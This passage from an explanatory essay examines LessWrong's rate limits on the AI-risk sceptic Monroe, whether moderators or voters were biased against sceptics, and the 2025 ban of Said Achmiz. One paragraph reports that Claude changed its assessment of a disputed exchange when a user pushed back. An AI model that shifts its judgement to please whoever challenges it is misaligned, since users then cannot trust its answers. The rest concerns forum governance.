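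These are good reasons not to write a report on every user, but weaker ones for not giving Monroe the few examples he asked for. If the problem was a pattern, no single comment could prove it, but three or four typical comments, with a sentence on each, would have illustrated it. The moderators had already spent time on three conversations with him. Examples might not have changed how he wrote, but they would have let him and other readers judge whether the criticism was accurate.

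Monroe concluded that moderation on LessWrong relied on gut feeling and would fail on subjects the moderators didn't understand. He wanted them to write down a model and test it against data, as X does with Community Notes, which lets users add corrections to posts. Another participant replied that most forums manage without precise rules, and that the very large ones that have them tend to be worse.

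The moderators offered little data on whether the limits improved LessWrong. One wrote that limits had made the team more willing to act in ambiguous cases, where a ban had seemed too harsh, and had led to fewer bitter disputes than bans. The same moderator wanted to know whether good writers enjoyed the site more and whether comment sections had improved, but thought other changes would make this hard to judge. habryka's impression was that the system introduced in 2023 had had a "relatively minor" effect, mostly because its limits were so loose, and he described the 2024 wave as an experiment with stronger limits.

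## Whether Monroe was restricted for his opinions or for the quality of his comments

Monroe's opinions could have led to his rate limits in three ways. The moderators might have disliked scepticism about AI doom and restricted people who expressed it. Voters might have downvoted sceptics, and the moderators might have relied on those votes. Or the forum's standards of argument might be neutrally worded but harder for outsiders to meet. More than one of these could be true.

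### Bias among the moderators

In his April 2024 post, Monroe wrote that he had expected the moderators to be restricting users for their views on AI, because he considered the site's owners firmly doom-leaning. He went through about 15 restricted users, noting their karma per comment, any heavily downvoted comments and, where he could tell, their views on AI. He labelled four doom-leaning. One of the four averaged 2.52 karma per comment, and Monroe thought that user's comments were well written. He concluded that AI views didn't explain the restrictions.

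Several people on the list were plausibly limited for reasons unrelated to doubting AI doom. One blamed a bad April Fools' joke about a movement that would plan only for the next 25 years, and didn't contest the limit. Another had posted a lot of material that a user said sounded like advertising. But Monroe attributed one person's limit to a downvoted opinion about AI that he thought was reasonable. The opinion was that enhancing human intelligence would raise all the problems of aligning AI, and more.

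A list like this proves little unless we know how common each view is among all commenters. Suppose LessWrong has 1,000 active commenters, 800 of them doom-leaning and 200 sceptical, and the moderators restrict four people from each side. They have then restricted 2 percent of the sceptics and 0.5 percent of the doom-leaning users. If each side had 500 members, the rates would be equal. Nobody in the thread knew how many commenters held each view. Monroe also left out several users with negative total karma because he thought the reason for their limits was obvious. If voters punish sceptics, the effect would show most clearly among those users.

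Even knowing the correct percentage of each side that was restricted wouldn't show whether the moderators were biased. Suppose that 40 people on each side write badly enough to deserve a limit, and the moderators restrict four from each. They have treated bad commenters equally, and a larger share of sceptics is restricted only because a larger share of them write badly. To distinguish this from bias, someone would have to judge the comments without relying on votes or on their own opinion of the conclusions. That is hard, because a reader who finds a conclusion absurd will usually find the argument for it weak.

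The same difficulty came up over omnizoid, another user on Monroe's list. In the comments on *The commenting restrictions on LessWrong seem bad*, one commenter wrote that omnizoid's case involved both the quality of the writing and its challenges to claims long dominant on the forum. The commenter could sympathise with both sides and suggested staying agnostic, but had the impression that the moderators thought such debates did more harm than good on average.

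habryka addressed the suspicion of bias directly in his reply to Monroe. He wrote that when he moderates, he always considers whether a disagreement is tempting him towards a particular decision. As a result, he felt that he needed a substantially stronger case to restrict people who disagreed with him than people who agreed. He said his job did not include enforcing his own opinions, and he asked users to complain if they saw moderators restrict someone for a view that the person had reached by sensible reasoning.

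He did feel entitled to judge how people reach their conclusions. He said LessWrong was probably the wrong place for people who mainly argue from authority, dislike speaking in probabilities, are uncomfortable holding several conflicting models in mind, or resist breaking things down into mechanisms. Sincere effort didn't count for much with him, because a person could try hard and still make discussions worse.

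habryka's statement is good evidence of what he intended, and the doom-leaning users on Monroe's list are consistent with it. It is weaker evidence of what he achieved, because people are poor judges of their own bias, and a moderator's disagreement with a conclusion can affect whether the reasoning looks sensible. Still, Ruby's complaint that Monroe hadn't reasoned in probabilities matches one of the habits habryka named, and a moderator could have made it about a doom-leaning user too. There is little support for the idea that the moderators deliberately restricted Monroe for his views. Unconscious bias is harder to rule out. One user proposed that moderators be able to attach a public reason to each limit, including what they valued in the person's work, which would at least have let outsiders compare how they treated each side.

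### Bias among the voters

Even if the moderators treated everyone alike, their restrictions could reflect bias among voters. The rule that flagged users in spring 2024 counted downvotes only from users with more than 1,000 karma. Suppose those high-karma users downvoted sceptics a little more readily, and the rule therefore flagged ten sceptics and five doom-leaning users whose comments were equally good. If the moderators then restricted 60 percent of each group, which was their overall rate, they would restrict six sceptics and three doom-leaning users.

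Monroe tried to show such a bias by comparing two users. One was Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who doubts the case for doom. Monroe considered Belrose one of the best contributors on what AI systems can do, and he pointed to a "wall of downvotes" on Belrose's comments. The other was Max H, who had argued with Monroe about escaped AI. Max H was very worried about AI and, in Monroe's view, had contradicted mainstream science and engineering. But Monroe picked both examples himself, and he conceded that Max H wrote better than everyone on his list of restricted users, so voters may just have been rewarding the writing. Belrose wasn't on the list either, so the downvotes had apparently not led to a restriction.

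The votes on Monroe's own comments are more suggestive. His February 2023 comment scored 22 points despite giving a probability of exactly zero, and most readers shared its conclusion. Two months later, he lost a lot of karma in the dispute over the *TIME* article, where his handling of probability again drew criticism. The second argument was more heated, and two examples are limited evidence, but the difference fits LessWrong's own concession that weak arguments do better when they support the common view.

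A participant in the April 2024 thread similarly attributed Monroe's recent upvotes to April Fools' Day jokes that, if sincere, would have matched the consensus among Yudkowsky's followers. If so, his better score that month doesn't show that his arguments had improved.

Posts by better-known sceptics scored well, however. On 21 March 2023, 17 days before Monroe's first limit, Quintin Pope (2023) published *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, a long reply to a podcast interview. Pope, an alignment researcher, put the chance of doom at about 5 percent and thought that we can learn almost nothing about how hard it is to align AI from comparisons with evolution, which Yudkowsky often used. The post received 359 points and 233 comments. That April, Pope argued in another post that evolution gives no reason to expect AI to suddenly outgrow its alignment, and it scored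 206. In February 2024 *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, which he wrote with Belrose, scored 101.

LessWrong's voters therefore rewarded strong scepticism in the same weeks that Monroe was losing karma. The comparison isn't exact, because a long post reaches more readers than a comment, a net score of 359 could include many downvotes, and Pope had an established reputation, with two earlier posts above 200 points. Even so, these scores are evidence against the idea that voters punish every sceptic.

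Paul Christiano's response to *AGI Ruin* did even better, but it is a less useful comparison. In a ranking saved after November 2024, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) was the second-highest-scoring post on the site, with 888 points to *AGI Ruin*'s 908. When someone called LessWrong an echo chamber of doom, another user answered that Christiano's post had held first place for a while. But Christiano begins by agreeing that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and permanently disempowering humanity, which Monroe considered unproven, so the score shows that readers welcome disagreement with Yudkowsky from someone who shares his basic worry.

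Matthew Barnett, another prominent user, complained that people on LessWrong interpreted him "significantly more accurately" when he wasn't expressing doubts about AI risk. His complaint is useful because it compares responses to the same writer on different subjects. It is also relevant to Monroe, who had cited one of Barnett's posts on X as making the same point as one of his own badly received comments.

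Barnett made the complaint during an argument with Garrett Baker, who told him that everyone had trouble understanding his writing. Another user found Barnett extremely clear. Someone gave the exchange to OpenAI's o3, whose answer was that Baker had misrepresented Barnett. Baker got the same answer from Claude, but the answer changed when he pushed back, so the models' answers didn't resolve much. Barnett accepted that he might be unusually unclear about AI risk, or that the subject might be unusually easy to misread, but he thought hostility to unpopular views explained much of the reaction.

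Comment scores can also depend on very few people. In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (2025), habryka wrote that fewer people vote on each successive reply in an argument. By about the third level, he thought, nearly all the votes came from moderators and a few very active users. He was describing threads involving one particular commenter, and he was partly guessing, since even administrators don't normally see who voted. If other long arguments are similar, some of Monroe's scores reflected the opinions of three or four people whose votes count for more.

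Voter bias probably contributed to Monroe's low scores, mainly by making readers less forgiving of his weaker comments. Nobody has measured how large the effect was.

### Standards that weigh more on outsiders

Pope opened his objections with the economist Robin Hanson's observation that small groups with surprising beliefs tend to develop their own language, which sceptical outsiders rarely bother to learn. The outsiders then argue that the belief is implausible in general, and the insiders complain that nobody has answered their specific arguments. Monroe made this kind of general objection when he appealed to the record of all technology.

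Pope instead took Yudkowsky's claims one by one. Yudkowsky had used ice cream to argue that training a mind for one purpose can leave it wanting something else. Evolution shaped people to want foods such as honey and meat, and they ended up preferring a food that hadn't existed. Pope's explanation was that ancestors who ate more sugar, fat and salt had more children, so evolution produced brains that reward eating those things. A person who eats ice cream gets that reward and becomes more likely to seek it out again. The preference forms only after the reward, so Pope concluded that developers should avoid rewarding an AI system for bad actions, though he didn't claim this would be easy. A reader who disagrees can say which step is wrong, which is harder to do when the argument is about whether AI resembles technology in general.

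Learning to argue like this takes time, and it takes more effort for some users than for others. According to the site's guide for new users, Yudkowsky's Sequences, which all users are supposed to know, have "rather large relevance to AI questions". The essays that teach newcomers how to reason on LessWrong therefore teach them much of the background to the case for doom. A commenter who leans towards doom can refer to that background in a phrase, while a sceptic has to show that they understand it and then explain what is wrong with it.

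The user jimrandomh held that some questions should count as settled. That is sensible for a forum that wants to make progress, and it works well for the rules of probability, but less well for the size of the danger from AI, which Pope and Yudkowsky estimate very differently even though both know the arguments. When LessWrong announced its tougher standards, it listed as an open question how familiar people should be with earlier discussions of AI before joining a thread about it. It had not published an answer when the moderators first limited Monroe.

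A sceptic also has more people to answer. habryka estimated that answering a critical comment to most readers' satisfaction takes about five times as long as writing it. He was concerned about the burden on authors, but the estimate also applies to a commenter with a minority view. If ten people each spend six minutes on a critical reply, answering them all adequately would take about five hours. A sceptic can ignore most of the replies, or answer quickly and lose karma. Monroe wrote a great many comments, which may partly explain why the moderators thought so many of them contained more assertion than argument.

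Some users advised Monroe to adapt. One recalled arriving in 2009, getting a lot of downvotes and being told, in effect, to read the Sequences closely and with some reverence. The advice worked, and the user was glad overall, but also became less kind in some ways to people who were very different. Another, who had helped to shape the community at the prediction market Manifold, recommended reading a forum for a while before writing there, to pick up norms that are hard to state. This is good advice for anyone who wants better votes, but it will suit future critics less well than future believers, because people who think the Sequences are mistaken about AI are the least likely to read them with reverence.

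Other users wanted the forum to be somewhat more lenient. One argued that contrarian positions, or ones that are wrong in intelligent ways, start valuable discussions even when nobody has argued for them clearly. Without such positions, people assume that everybody already knows the answer, and some important ideas never get debated. This user thought LessWrong had too little of this kind of disruption.

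A user who had already stopped participating wrote that they had been rate-limited after a similar thread a year earlier. The user thought LessWrong required people to agree with a body of supposed knowledge before they could take part, and that better conversations were happening elsewhere. The same comment likened Yudkowsky to a bad L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, so the moderators may have objected to the user's tone as well as the disagreement. But such departures matter even when the limit was justified, because they leave fewer sceptics to vote on other sceptics' comments.

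### The ban of Said Achmiz

On 22 August 2025, habryka banned Said Achmiz, one of LessWrong's most persistent critics, for three years. habryka's stated reasons concerned how Achmiz commented, not his views on AI. According to habryka, Achmiz would ask a question or make a brief criticism that implied an author had failed in some duty, dismiss the author's answers, and then deny having implied any judgement. Authors felt obliged to keep responding and eventually gave up. habryka considered Achmiz one of the people who had most shaped the forum's culture, and said he had spent around 100 hours almost every year trying to change how Achmiz commented.

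Achmiz's case makes it more believable that Monroe's manner bothered the moderators rather than his opinions, since they were willing to remove Achmiz, a much more influential user, over his manner. habryka wrote that tone was "very much a thing" they would pay attention to, and Raemon had complained about Monroe's tone in 2023. The moderators were far more patient with Achmiz, though. One first warned him in about 2017, but he didn't receive a three-month rate limit until 2023. It allowed him three comments a week on each post, while Monroe's three-month limit allowed one comment a week in total.

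The announcement also said that habryka makes the final decision in such cases. He had considered recruiting independent judges, but thought good ones would be expensive and that committee members seldom care enough about the result. Users who object can complain to him, leave, or try to persuade Yudkowsky or the board of Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation habryka runs, to replace him. A sceptic who suspects bias would therefore have to appeal to the moderator who made the decision, to the board, or to Yudkowsky, the forum's best-known advocate of the case for doom.

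In a comment on habryka's announcement, one user called the ban "a critical step backwards" for the site. In May 2026 a friend of Achmiz, who had written more than 100 LessWrong posts, published *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"*. It argued that in the complaints habryka had summarised, nobody said the harsh commenters were wrong. For instance, habryka had objected to how Achmiz dismissed an author's explanation of yeast, but had not discussed whether the dismissal was correct. If moderators don't consider whether criticism is correct, they may remove a critic for being right in an unpleasant way. In Monroe's case, the moderators did tell him that his reasoning was weak.

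The critique also challenged habryka's argument that banned users have plenty of other places to go. When habryka relaunched LessWrong in 2017, he endorsed the idea that its community needed a single place for its conversation, where everyone could be expected to have read the same posts and would answer each other's objections. Monroe also argued elsewhere, including on the Effective Altruism Forum, but most of the people he wanted to persuade were on LessWrong.
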